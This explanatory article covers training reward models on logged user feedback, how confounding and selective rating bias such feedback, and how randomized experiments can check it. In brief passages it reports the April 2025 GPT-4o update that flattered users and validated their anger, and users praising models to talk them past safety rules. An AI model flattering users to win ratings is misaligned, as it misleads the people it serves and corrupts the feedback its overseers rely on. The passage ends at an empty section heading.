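# Checking logged user feedback against randomized experiments when training reward models

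## Reward models, user feedback and potential outcomes

A reward model scores a response to a prompt by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The human feedback can come from paid annotators or from a deployed product's log, which holds prompts, responses and any ratings or reactions users chose to give. Logged feedback is cheap and comes from the people the product serves. But users choose what to ask, which model to use and which responses to rate, so a kind of response may get good ratings because of who happened to see it. A randomized experiment can reveal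 this because it assigns responses to users by chance.

### From judgments to a reward

The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the accompanying course, takes a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue: one response describes how the atmosphere scatters short wavelengths, and the other trails off into "basically just physics". The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such picks into scores. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

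P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring y₁, which rises to 73% if y₁ scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Developers usually build the scorer by taking an existing language model, adding a small layer that outputs one number per response, and adjusting the weights to minimize −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. A pair has a loss of 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so pairs in the wrong order have more influence on the weights.

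The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), which recasts preference data in the language of causal inference, points out that the likelihood stays the same even if the amount added varies freely from prompt to prompt. The errors to worry about are therefore those that affect one response to a prompt more than the other. If some users judge everything generously, their generosity cancels out when it lifts both responses equally, but when it lifts one more, the reward model's scores will count the excess as quality.

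A thumbs-up rates a single response rather than comparing two, so developers can train a classifier instead. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can leave on a message. They trained on a million examples, labeled 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. The loss was binary cross-entropy, which for a predicted probability p of a heart equals −log p on examples with a heart and −log(1 − p) on the rest. The zeros include responses that users liked but did not react to, a case of selective rating, in which satisfaction affects whether someone rates at all. A user's generosity also no longer cancels out, because the ratings of two competing responses usually come from different people.

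The next stage is reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it plainly: developers give the language model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and update it to make the higher-rated ones more likely. The usual objective, in Lambert's notation, is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions lie and β sets the price of drifting. At the exact optimum of that objective, the odds of writing y₁ rather than y₂ equal the starting model's odds multiplied by

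exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

Errors in the reward difference therefore change the odds exponentially. When β is 0.5, overestimating the difference by 1 multiplies the odds by about seven.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o with several changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

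### Who does the choosing

Paid annotation gives a team the most control, because the team writes the instructions and decides which prompts and responses each annotator sees. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks and much of the early data going to waste. Lambert also reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. The weakness, Han and colleagues argue, is that expert annotators who follow a guideline may not share the priorities of everyday users. Annotators also grade advice they don't need themselves, such as which painkiller to take for a headache.

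With volunteered feedback, the user experiences the outcome and also makes nearly all the choices. Each label costs almost nothing, since the product is running anyway, but labels are scarce. Users of Meta's chatbot left a heart on about 0.1% of messages, so collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users left thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports that the Asta research tools produced. People who click may also differ from people who do not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that its thumbs data may over-represent both very good and very bad interactions.

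Some products take an intermediate approach, showing a user two responses side by side and asking them to choose one. ChatGPT once did this with Lambert, whose *Lecture 8* reproduces the screen. The company controls which responses are compared, but the user still supplies the prompt and can ignore the request to choose.

A randomized experiment makes one or more of these choices at random. An A/B test is a live experiment that randomly assigns users or messages to different versions, which determines the response someone sees. Randomized solicitation randomly selects which messages carry a request for a rating. Experiments require engineering work and waiting, and some users receive a response that may turn out worse. They also yield fewer labels than their traffic suggests. Han and colleagues ran a three-way A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, and at a reaction rate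 of 0.1%, a million messages bring in only about a thousand hearts. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, a 2018 paper on combining observational and experimental data, describes the same tradeoff in general terms: experimental data avoid the hidden bias that observational data may carry, but are often smaller in scale or narrower in scope.

### One question, two possible answers

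Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. The assistant could give a technical answer, with drug classes and kidney function, or a plain one. Let Y(technical) be the judgment this person would give on seeing the technical answer, 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and let Y(plain) be their judgment on seeing the plain one. Statisticians call these two quantities potential outcomes. Both are facts about the person before the assistant replies, and only one of them ever becomes visible. (For the moment, suppose that everyone rates what they see.)

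The notation relies on two assumptions, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states explicitly. The first is that one user's judgment does not depend on which answers other users received. The second is that "technical answer" is well defined. A language model rarely writes the same text twice, so the label covers a family of texts, and a team has to fix the model and the instructions that produce them before the comparison is meaningful.

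What a team wants to know is the average effect of one kind of response against the other,

τ = E[Y(technical) − Y(plain)],

where E stands for the average over all users. What it can compute from its records is the log contrast,

ω = E[Y among those who saw technical] − E[Y among those who saw plain].

In *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, Liu and Xie (2025) identify the gap between these two quantities as the basic difficulty of causal inference. The first concerns everyone's judgment of both answers, while the second compares two groups of people, each judging only the answer it received.

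How far a difference in logged feedback can be from the true effect depends on how users came to see the responses they rated. *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates this with 500 simulated patients and a treatment whose average effect is close to −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who knows both potential outcomes for each patient, treats only those whom the treatment will not harm. The average outcome is then 2.17 higher among treated patients than among untreated ones. When a second doctor decides by coin toss, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. Users of a chat product are more like the first doctor, though only slightly, because over time they settle on the model and the phrasing that get them answers they like.

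In the ibuprofen case, the obvious potential confounder is the user's expertise. A nurse may phrase the question in clinical terms or pick a more advanced model, and therefore get the technical answer, and is also better able to appreciate it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives expertise as an example of a variable that influences both what a user sees and what the user prefers, which is what makes it a confounder. If the log doesn't record expertise, it is an unmeasured confounder.

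If the log records which users are nurses, the team can compare nurses who saw the technical answer with nurses who saw the plain one, and do the same for other users. X denotes all the recorded variables, including the prompt, whose wording already provides a good deal of information about the user. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, given X, which response a user saw is independent of the pair Y(technical), Y(plain). This means that among users with the same X, those who saw the technical answer would have judged either answer just as those who saw the plain one would.

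The comparison also requires overlap, which means that every kind of user has some chance of seeing either answer. Formally, 0 < e(X) < 1 for every kind of user, where the propensity e(X) is the probability that a user with recorded variables X sees the technical answer. If every nurse gets the technical answer, the log contains no nurse's judgment of the plain one, and recording the profession does not help. A second propensity, the probability that a user leaves a rating, matters when some users don't leave one. When unconfoundedness and overlap both hold, the contrast within each group of similar users equals the average effect in that group, and averaging over the groups gives τ.

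The two conditions are somewhat in tension. Recording more about users makes unconfoundedness easier to believe, but it also divides them into smaller groups, and everyone in a small enough group may have seen the same kind of answer.

### What the log leaves out

A team cannot check unconfoundedness from its log alone. Suppose 1,000 users have identical recorded variables, and half saw a technical answer while the other half saw a plain one. The technical answer pleased 80% of its readers and the plain one 60%, so the log contrast is 20 percentage points. The table shows two ways to fill in how each user would have reacted to the answer they didn't see.

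| | Would like technical | Would like plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** the 500 who saw technical | 80% (logged) | 60% (missing) |
| **Case 1:** the 500 who saw plain | 80% (missing) | 60% (logged) |
| **Case 1:** all 1,000 | 80% | 60% |
| **Case 2:** the 500 who saw technical | 80% (logged) | 70% (missing) |
| **Case 2:** the 500 who saw plain | 30% (missing) | 60% (logged) |
| **Case 2:** all 1,000 | 55% | 65% |

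In the first case, unconfoundedness holds and the technical answer is better by 20 points on average. In the second, the people who saw the technical answer are mostly clinicians, who like it and are easy to please in general, while other users find it baffling. The plain answer is then better by 10 points on average. The logged numbers are the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on these thumbs would score the technical answer higher in both. In the second case, this would train the language model to give an answer that is worse for the average user.

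The missing percentages could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, so the log by itself is compatible with any average effect from −40 to +60 points. More traffic does not narrow that range, because the log includes only one of the two judgments for each new user. Liu and Xie conclude that nobody can test unconfoundedness from observational data alone. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) concludes that when an unrecorded variable causes part of the confounding, the recorded variables are generally not enough to determine the average effect.

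Letting the same person regenerate the response and rate the second version does not recover the missing judgment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of someone who takes an aspirin after leaving an earlier headache untreated, and it treats the same person at two times as two units, each with its own pair of potential outcomes. Similarly, a user who has already read the technical answer knows more when reading the plain one, and may be annoyed. A side-by-side display does collect one person's judgment of both answers at once, but that judgment is relative and comes only from users who chose to respond.

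Randomization ensures that which answer people see doesn't depend on how they would judge either one, although each person's second judgment is still missing. If a coin flip decides who gets the technical answer, both groups will have about the same proportion of clinicians and of every other type of user, whether or not the log records that type. The difference in mean judgment between the groups, called the experimental contrast, then estimates τ without any assumption about X. In the second case of the table, it would be about −10 points, while the log shows +20. Liu and Xie base their test on this kind of gap between experiment and log.

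A team that could randomize everything would not need logged user feedback, but few teams can. The rest need to know when they can train on their logs and what they must randomize to find out.

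## Finding where a feedback log can mislead

One entry in a feedback log consists of the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, a technical answer, and a thumbs-up. The user made most of the choices behind this entry, the company made a few, and a random number generator determined one. A team auditing its log can go through these choices in order and check who or what determined each one and whether the log records what that choice depended on.

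| Step | Who or what decides | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | The user | People with different tastes ask different questions, or word the same question differently |
| Picking a model | The user, or the company's routing software | The users of one model may be easier to please than the users of another |
| Assembling the model's input | The company, partly from the user's past | Memory, chat history and hidden instructions may reflect facts about the user that the log omits |
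| Writing the response | Chance, given the input | None, if the log holds the whole input |
| Continuing, regenerating or leaving | The user | Second attempts go mostly to people who disliked the first |
| Rating | The user | Satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates |
| Turning the reaction into a label | The company | Software may misread a written reaction, or treat silence as dislike |

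### The random step and what spoils it

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one at random, and repeating. The probabilities depend only on the model, its settings and the text in its input. Two users with the same input, model and settings therefore have the same probability of getting any given response, regardless of anything else about them, such as their profession or patience. Let C be the complete input, model version and settings. Given C, the response is independent of the user's potential outcomes. This condition, called unconfoundedness, follows here from how the software works.

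A team can estimate the propensity of a technical answer, which is the probability that the model gives one for a particular input, by running the model on that input a few hundred times and counting the technical answers. Most observational studies have no comparably good way to estimate propensities.

The guarantee no longer holds when the log lacks a part of C that is related to the user. Suppose 1,000 people ask about ibuprofen in the same words, and 200 of them are nurses. The product has a memory feature, which copies facts from earlier conversations into the model's input, so the model gives the technical answer to 80% of the nurses and 20% of the others. Among nurses, the technical answer pleases 90% and the plain one 80%. Among the others, the technical answer pleases 50% and the plain one 60%. Over all 1,000 people, the technical answer would please 58% and the plain one 64%. But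 nurses make up half of the 320 people who saw the technical answer, and only 40 of the 680 who saw the plain one. As a result, the log shows that the technical answer pleased 70% of the people who saw it and the plain one 61%. If the log stored the contents of memory, the team could compare the answers separately for nurses and for the others, and recover the plain answer's 6-point lead.

Logs can omit other parts of the input too. Companies put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation, and they change it over time and between apps. If the phone app's instructions ask for short answers and phone users are in more of a hurry, a log that omits the app will mix the effects of brevity and hurry. C also includes search results, uploaded files and the choice of model, whether the user or routing software made that choice.

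A complete log is not enough if the training pipeline discards part of it. To protect privacy or save computation, engineers may remove memory and earlier turns from the examples and train the reward model on only the last prompt and response. The confounding then returns, even though the log contained everything needed to remove it.

Users who regenerate an answer were usually unhappy with the first one, so second answers go disproportionately to demanding users and hard questions. A team can compare retries with other retries if the log keeps the first answer and marks the second as a retry. If the log keeps only the final answer, failed first answers never count against the style that produced them.

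Controlling for everything recorded in the log can also remove the overlap needed for a comparison. If one model nearly always writes technical answers and another nearly always writes plain ones, comparing users of the same model removes the confounding but leaves very few answers in the other style to compare. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is, has a similar effect because near zero the model writes almost the same answer every time.

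In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the usual conditions of causal inference to preference data. The recorded choice must be the one the user would make on seeing that prompt and those responses, and what a user gets to judge must be unconfounded. Overlap is hard to define for text because hardly any response appears twice, so it has to hold for the underlying qualities that people care about. If every truthful response in the data is also well organized, a reward model cannot learn which of the two qualities people were rewarding.

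A team that checks its model only on held-out entries from its own log will not notice this, because the two qualities are also correlated in those entries.

### Does the choice of prompt count as a bias?

Honest ratings can mislead a model when readers choose what they read. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of hate speech. People who use hate speech are more likely to engage with hateful posts and to rate them highly. The average rating from those who chose to read a text then differs from the average it would get if everyone read it. A developer who uses such ratings to train hate speech out of a language model will leave some of it in.

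Lin and colleagues propose assigning texts to readers at random. Crowdsourcing platforms often do this already, so they treat crowdsourced ratings as randomized experiments. To test the effect of a confounded reward, they used an experiment in which people read short texts about the Hong Kong protests and said, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far the United States should support Hong Kong. They flipped the sign of every answer, trained a predictor on the result, and optimized a language model against that predictor. The model's texts did significantly worse than those of a model optimized the same way on the true answers. Flipping every answer is about as bad as confounding can get, so a team can't infer from this result how large the problem is in a real log.

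In a chat product, the user writes the prompt that shapes the response but doesn't pick the response itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of experts, who ask more technical questions and also prefer more technical answers. Whether this is a bias depends on where the team will use the reward model.

Suppose nurses ask about "NSAIDs with an ACE inhibitor" and other people ask about "ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills". A reward model trained on their ratings will favor technical answers to the first wording and plain answers to the second. The company wants this, as long as the same sorts of people keep using the same wordings. For a given prompt, the relevant average is over the people who send it. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would be worse here, because it would replace those people's ratings with ratings from others who might never send the prompt.

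A feedback log can mislead when a prompt comes from someone unlike its usual author, such as a patient who copies clinical wording from a leaflet. Reward models also generalize between prompts, so a model that learns to score jargon highly on nurses' questions can do the same on questions that nurses rarely ask.

In the extreme case, every clinically worded question comes from someone who likes technical answers, so the log has no data on how other users would judge answers to those questions. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix this lack of overlap between users and prompts.

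So the choice of prompt defines the population that the product serves, and it becomes a bias when the reward model has to work for a different population. But if the choice of response to a given prompt depends on something unrecorded about the user, as in the memory example, it biases the reward even for the people already in the log.

Some prompts reveal a preference that a company may not want to serve. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' written reactions in two public collections of conversations: WildChat, from a free chat service that people used for daily tasks, and LMSYS, from a site where people compare models. In each collection, they compared 1,000 user messages that led to praise with 1,000 random ones and found that the first group was slightly more toxic. Some users praised the model for not refusing an inappropriate request.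 In LMSYS, many used praise to try to talk the model out of its safety rules. Recording more about the user would not fix this problem, because such praise is not a sincere judgment of the response.

A reaction can also be sincere and still apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is fair, but a reward model that generalizes from it would score recipes with cheese lower for everyone. The researchers had a language model classify critical reactions in real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% should apply to anyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of those judgments.

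It is unclear whether these problems harm a trained model. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models to favor praised responses and avoid criticized ones. Vicuna-7B's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. Mistral-7B improved or stayed about the same. Biased feedback could explain the losses, but so could bad labels. In fully annotated conversations, the software that detected the feedback was right only 55% of the time about whether a message was praise, criticism or neither.

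The scoring may also be at fault. A language model graded the benchmark, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such judges often miss improvements that came from user feedback. They compared pairs of revisions from real conversations in which the revision written with the feedback fixed the user's complaint and the one written without it did not. Their judge preferred the successful revision 34% of the time when a large model had written both, and 54% when a small one had. These figures are also uncertain, because the automatic check for whether a revision fixed the complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations.

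### How selective rating changes the score

Even if the sampler assigns responses fairly and every user is sincere, users still decide whether to rate. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, found thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, in about 120 of 6,300 conversations. Rating habits also vary widely. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users on how often they press the thumbs buttons. Of those who gave a frequency, about 29% said most times or every time they used ChatGPT, and 35% said sometimes. People probably overstate how often they rate, but any log will still reflect the tastes of habitual raters more than those of people who seldom rate.

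The effect on a reward model is easy to derive. Let q be the share of users whom a response satisfies, r₊ the probability that a satisfied user rates it, and r₋ the probability that a dissatisfied user does. Suppose satisfied raters click thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones thumbs-down. By Bayes' rule, approval among raters is

q r₊ / (q r₊ + (1 − q) r₋).

Dividing this by the share of thumbs-down and taking logarithms gives

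log-odds of approval among raters = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(r₊ / r₋).

The first term is the true log-odds of satisfaction, and the second is the rating offset. A classifier trained on the thumbs learns their sum as its score. The formula holds whatever the reason for the difference in rates. Satisfaction may prompt the click, or the people who like a response may happen to be habitual clickers.

Suppose two styles of response, A and B, are written for the same prompts. A ends on a friendly note, and B ends after the answer. A coin flip decides which style each user sees, so there is no confounding. Satisfied users are somewhat more likely to click after the friendly ending.

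| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 60% | 55% |
| Satisfied users who rate | 3% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 1% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up per 100,000 messages | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| Thumbs-down per 100,000 messages | 400 | 450 |
| Approval among raters | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| True log-odds of satisfaction | 0.405 | 0.201 |
| Rating offset | 1.099 | 0.693 |
| Log-odds among raters | 1.504 | 0.894 |

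Style A is better, but the reward model puts its lead at 0.61 when the true gap is 0.20. With β at 0.5, the optimum of reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of writing A rather than B by 3.4, compared with 1.5 under the true gap. If the satisfied users' rates were reversed, at 2% for A and 3% for B, the reward model's gap would be −0.20 and training would push the language model toward B, the worse style.

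Only the difference between the two offsets does this. If satisfied users rated both styles at 3%, both scores would rise by 1.099 and the gap would stay at 0.20. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt therefore doesn't harm the reward model, however large it is. It can still shrink or widen differences in percentage points. In this example, approval would be 81.8% for A and 78.6% for B, 3 points apart instead of 5. All this assumes that the reward model can fit each prompt separately. A model that pools prompts may attribute an offset caused by the topic to features of the response.

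A large common offset is a bigger concern for product managers than for reward modelers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to user ratings but 83% according to a corrected estimate, which was needed because nobody asked all the users. If a single offset explained the gap, dissatisfied users would have to rate about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. The dashboard would be badly wrong, but a reward model trained on the same ratings could still rank responses correctly if the factor of 9.5 applied equally to all of them.

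Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from 2022, is a rare case in which messages that users hadn't rated were also judged. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to judge samples of liked, disliked and unrated messages. When the results are weighted by the size of each group, the crowdworkers would call about 82% of all messages good but only 68% of the rated ones. This gap arose because users rated 6.8% of the bad messages and 3.3% of the good ones, an offset of about −0.7. Only 48% of the ratings were thumbs-up, and the further drop from 68% reflects disagreement between users and crowdworkers, who approved of more than half the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical. Selective rating and a difference in taste both lowered the share of thumbs-up ratings, and the two effects could not have been separated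 using the thumbs alone.

The thumbs alone also cannot determine the offset. For each style, the log gives two numbers, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down per message, but the formula has three unknowns. Style A's 1,800 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down fit the true values, but they also fit a style that satisfies 90% of users, if 2% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users rate it. Without further information, A's true satisfaction could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.6%. Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem in simulations with sparse ratings, where every version of their statistical model that lacked outside knowledge about rating rates missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points.

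A team can at least ask whether the offset is likely to differ between the responses it compares. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022), on self-selection in online reviews, notes that people with extreme experiences, good or bad, are more likely to give feedback than people with moderate ones. A style that delights some users will therefore collect more thumbs-up than one that mildly pleases the same number. Flattery, jokes and confident claims could plausibly change the offset, as could anything that changes the screen, such as an answer long enough to push the buttons out of sight.

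Reactions without a negative version, such as copying a response, add a further problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a copy as the product of two yes-or-no variables, whether the user likes the response and whether the user acts on it. Someone who asks a factual question may copy a good answer into a document, while someone who is just chatting rarely copies anything. If a team counts every uncopied response as a failure, the classifier learns the log-odds of q r₊. With the numbers for A and B, these log-odds differ by 0.50, and most of that gap comes from the willingness to click.

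Wang and colleagues took three datasets with known preferences and hid some of the positive labels, with a probability that depended on the true preference. A reward model that treated everything unlabeled as negative explained 12% of the variance in the true labels on one dataset, 15% on another and 55% on the third. Their correction raised these figures to 31%, 52% and 79%, which are still below 100%, so some of the original shortfall comes from labels that are hard to predict anyway.

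Side-by-side choices do not escape selective rating either, since users can skip the question. Let p be the share of users who prefer y₁ to y₂, a₁ the probability that someone with that preference answers, and a₂ the same for those who prefer y₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of p equal the difference in scores, so

log-odds of choosing y₁ among those who answer = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + log(a₁ / a₂).

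If 55% of users prefer A, and 30% of them respond compared with 20% of those who prefer B, then A wins 64.7% of the recorded choices. The learned gap is again 0.61 instead of 0.20. Randomly swapping the left and right positions, a common precaution, cancels a habit of picking the left-hand answer but does not correct this error.

The usual checks on a reward model can miss this distortion too. If log(a₁ / a₂) equals the difference between two numbers, one for each response, the distorted choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the model fits them as well as it would fit undistorted ones. Accuracy on held-out choices may even improve. For example, always predicting A is correct for 55% of all users, but for 65% of those who answered.

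## Designing the randomized comparison

In an experiment, researchers use a random number generator to make a choice that users would otherwise make. To study feedback, they can randomize which response a user sees, whether the user is asked for a rating, or which item the user judges.

| What the team randomizes | Bias this removes | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Response:** a coin flip picks style A or style B | Confounding, because taste no longer affects who sees which style | Whether to rate |
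| **Request:** a draw picks the messages that carry a request for a rating | Over-representation of people who volunteer ratings, if nearly everyone answers | Whether to answer |
| **Item:** a draw picks the song, text or conversation that a person judges | The tendency to seek out things one expects to like | Whether to take part |

Randomizing which users are asked for a rating does not remove confounding. In the ibuprofen example with the memory feature, the wrong answer would still get better ratings even if the company asked all 1,000 people and everyone answered.

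Randomizing the item works well for songs and short texts, which anyone can judge. In a chat product, the person who wrote each prompt should usually judge the response, so a team will randomize the response and the request instead.

### An A/B test scored by volunteered thumbs

Suppose a team doubts its log on the two styles from the earlier example, A with a friendly ending and B without one. A actually satisfies 60% of users and B 55%, but the log shows 81.8% approval for A and 71.0% for B. The team runs an A/B test, assigning each style to 100,000 new messages by coin flip and leaving the thumbs buttons as they are. The test also gives 81.8% and 71.0%, which makes the log look trustworthy even though both sources show more than double A's true lead of 5 percentage points.

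The coin flip makes the people who saw A comparable to the people who saw B, but the 2,200 who rated A are not comparable to the 1,550 who rated B, because the friendly ending persuaded more satisfied users to click. This effect is present wherever users choose whether to rate, including in an experiment.

A bigger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong estimate. With 100,000 messages per style, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead is already about 8 to 14 points, which excludes the true lead of 5.

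The test correctly measures the style's effect on clicks, since the style caused the difference in thumbs-up per message. But the team can't tell how much of that difference comes from satisfying more people and how much from getting satisfied people to click.

### Song ratings at Yahoo

A study of online radio shows how much volunteered ratings can differ from assigned ones. Yahoo's LaunchCast service let listeners give the current song one to five stars and used the ratings to choose what to play next. In 2006, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked listeners to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007) compares these ratings with those the same listeners had entered while using the service.

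The dataset that Marlin and Zemel (2009) used in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* has 54,000 ratings of random songs, from 5,400 listeners, and about 250,000 ratings of self-chosen songs, from 15,400 listeners. Four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. For each number of stars, Marlin and colleagues estimated the probability that a rating would end up in the log. They took the share of all listener-song pairs that had that rating in the log and divided it by the share of random songs that got it. They used 400 listeners for this and found:

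| Stars the listener would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the log has the rating | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star song was about 16 times as likely as a one-star song to have a rating in the log. But when asked which songs they rated "very often", 94% of listeners said songs they loved, 78% said songs they hated, and 37% said songs they felt neutral about. The log and the survey probably differ because LaunchCast seldom played songs that a listener would hate. Assigning songs at random removes the effects of both what the service played and what listeners chose to rate, but it doesn't show how large each effect was.

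The choice of test data also changed which prediction method looked best. Marlin and Zemel trained several methods on self-chosen ratings. On other self-chosen ratings, a simple model that ignored selection predicted significantly better than two versions that allowed for it, but both versions did significantly better than the simple model on random songs. In the earlier study, the average error on random songs was 1.21 stars for the simple model and 0.71 for a version that used the estimated chances in the table.

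The study randomized the songs but not the participants, who joined by clicking a link. The main analysis kept only those who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs. Because people might rate differently in a survey than in normal use, Marlin and colleagues checked about 1,700 ratings where a listener had rated the same song in both settings, and the two agreed well.

The numbers probably don't apply to chat products. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) argue in *Recommender Systems* that the form of the bias depends on what people gain by rating. LaunchCast listeners rated songs to hear them more or less often, so they had little reason to rate songs they felt neutral about. A thumbs-down in a chat product often has no visible effect, so a different mix of people may click it.

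### What current products randomize

Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small number of ChatGPT users get the new model, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The test randomizes which model users get, but users still decide whether to rate a response. The results looked good for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew because it flattered users.

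Google occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its site for trying out models, two responses to their prompt and asks which they prefer. Both responses answer the same person's prompt, so differences between users can't favor one of them. Google might choose when to ask at random or by a rule, such as asking only in long conversations. Only random selection would make the people asked representative of all users.

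Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, collects feedback through a session survey, and a setting controls the probability that the survey appears. This randomizes which sessions are surveyed, but not the responses users see. Each survey answer also covers a whole session, which may contain dozens of responses, while training a reward model requires knowing which of them the user liked.

To compare styles A and B, a team needs to randomly choose which style to use, as OpenAI's tests do with versions, and whether to ask the user for feedback, as Claude Code does. It needs to make both choices separately for each response.

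### Setting up the experiment

The team should start by choosing one outcome to measure in both sources. If the log contains thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the experiment should collect them too, with the same buttons and wording. Otherwise, a gap between the sources may come from a difference in the question. A side-by-side choice can't replace a thumbs rating because it doesn't measure satisfaction. In *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user describes having to choose between two wrong answers. That choice still records one answer as better, while thumbs ratings would have recorded both as failures. Timing can also matter because people may judge a recipe differently after cooking it.

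Next, the team decides whether to randomize by user, conversation or message. Randomizing by message gives the most data, but messages in a conversation affect one another. Someone who has just read three friendly endings may find a fourth tiresome, and the earlier turns stay in the model's input, so their style can influence the next response. Randomizing by conversation avoids most of this carryover, unless a memory feature takes text from one conversation to the next. Randomizing by user prevents one style from affecting judgments of the other, and shows how people feel about a style after weeks of reading it. But there are fewer users than messages, and ratings from the same user tend to be alike, so the estimate is less precise.

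When an experiment randomizes whole users or conversations, ratings after the first response may not be comparable. If the friendly ending keeps people chatting and the plain one doesn't, later messages in the two groups will come from different kinds of people asking different questions. Comparing those later ratings message by message then brings back the selection bias that randomization was supposed to remove.

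One solution is to give each message a small, fixed chance of entering the experiment, admit each user only once, and randomize only the response to that message. The earlier conversation comes from normal use of the product, so both groups have similar histories, and those histories resemble the ones in the log. The experiment then measures the effect of one response after a typical history, which is close to what a reward model has to score. It doesn't measure how people react to the tenth friendly ending in a row, because that would require assigning each user to one style for all their messages.

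The log and the experiment should also cover the same model version, period and population. A new model may write better friendly endings than the old one, and students may make up a larger share of users in September than in July. If the team runs the experiment only on employees or free accounts, the comparison depends on transportability, which means that the effect measured in those users also holds for the users in the log. Privacy settings can narrow the population without anyone noticing. Claude Code's survey is off by default for anyone who disables telemetry, the usage data the tool sends back. The team should therefore compare the experiment with log entries from users who could have received a request.

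For each message in the experiment, the team should store the complete input, the model version and settings, the results of both random draws, and the probabilities used in those draws. It should also record whether the feedback request appeared on screen and whether the user answered, dismissed or ignored it. Messages without an answer have to stay in the data because they are needed to calculate the answer rate.

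The safest time to randomly select messages for a feedback request is before the model responds. Many natural rules, such as asking only after someone has spent 30 seconds on an answer or reached the end of a long conversation, favor satisfied users. If a user clicks thumbs up or down before the request appears, the team should count that as an answer, because excluding such messages would remove the most eager raters from the sample.

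Each style needs its own requests. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) corrected recommender-system ratings for selection, and the corrections worked better when the chance of rating could depend on both the item and the rating. A team that measures selective rating only on style A therefore shouldn't assume the same correction will work for B.

Finally, the team should make answering easy. A request that takes one tap to answer, sits directly below the response and appears rarely will probably get more answers than a pop-up form. Leaving a random group of users without any requests also helps the team see whether asking changes how people use the product.

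### When people refuse to answer

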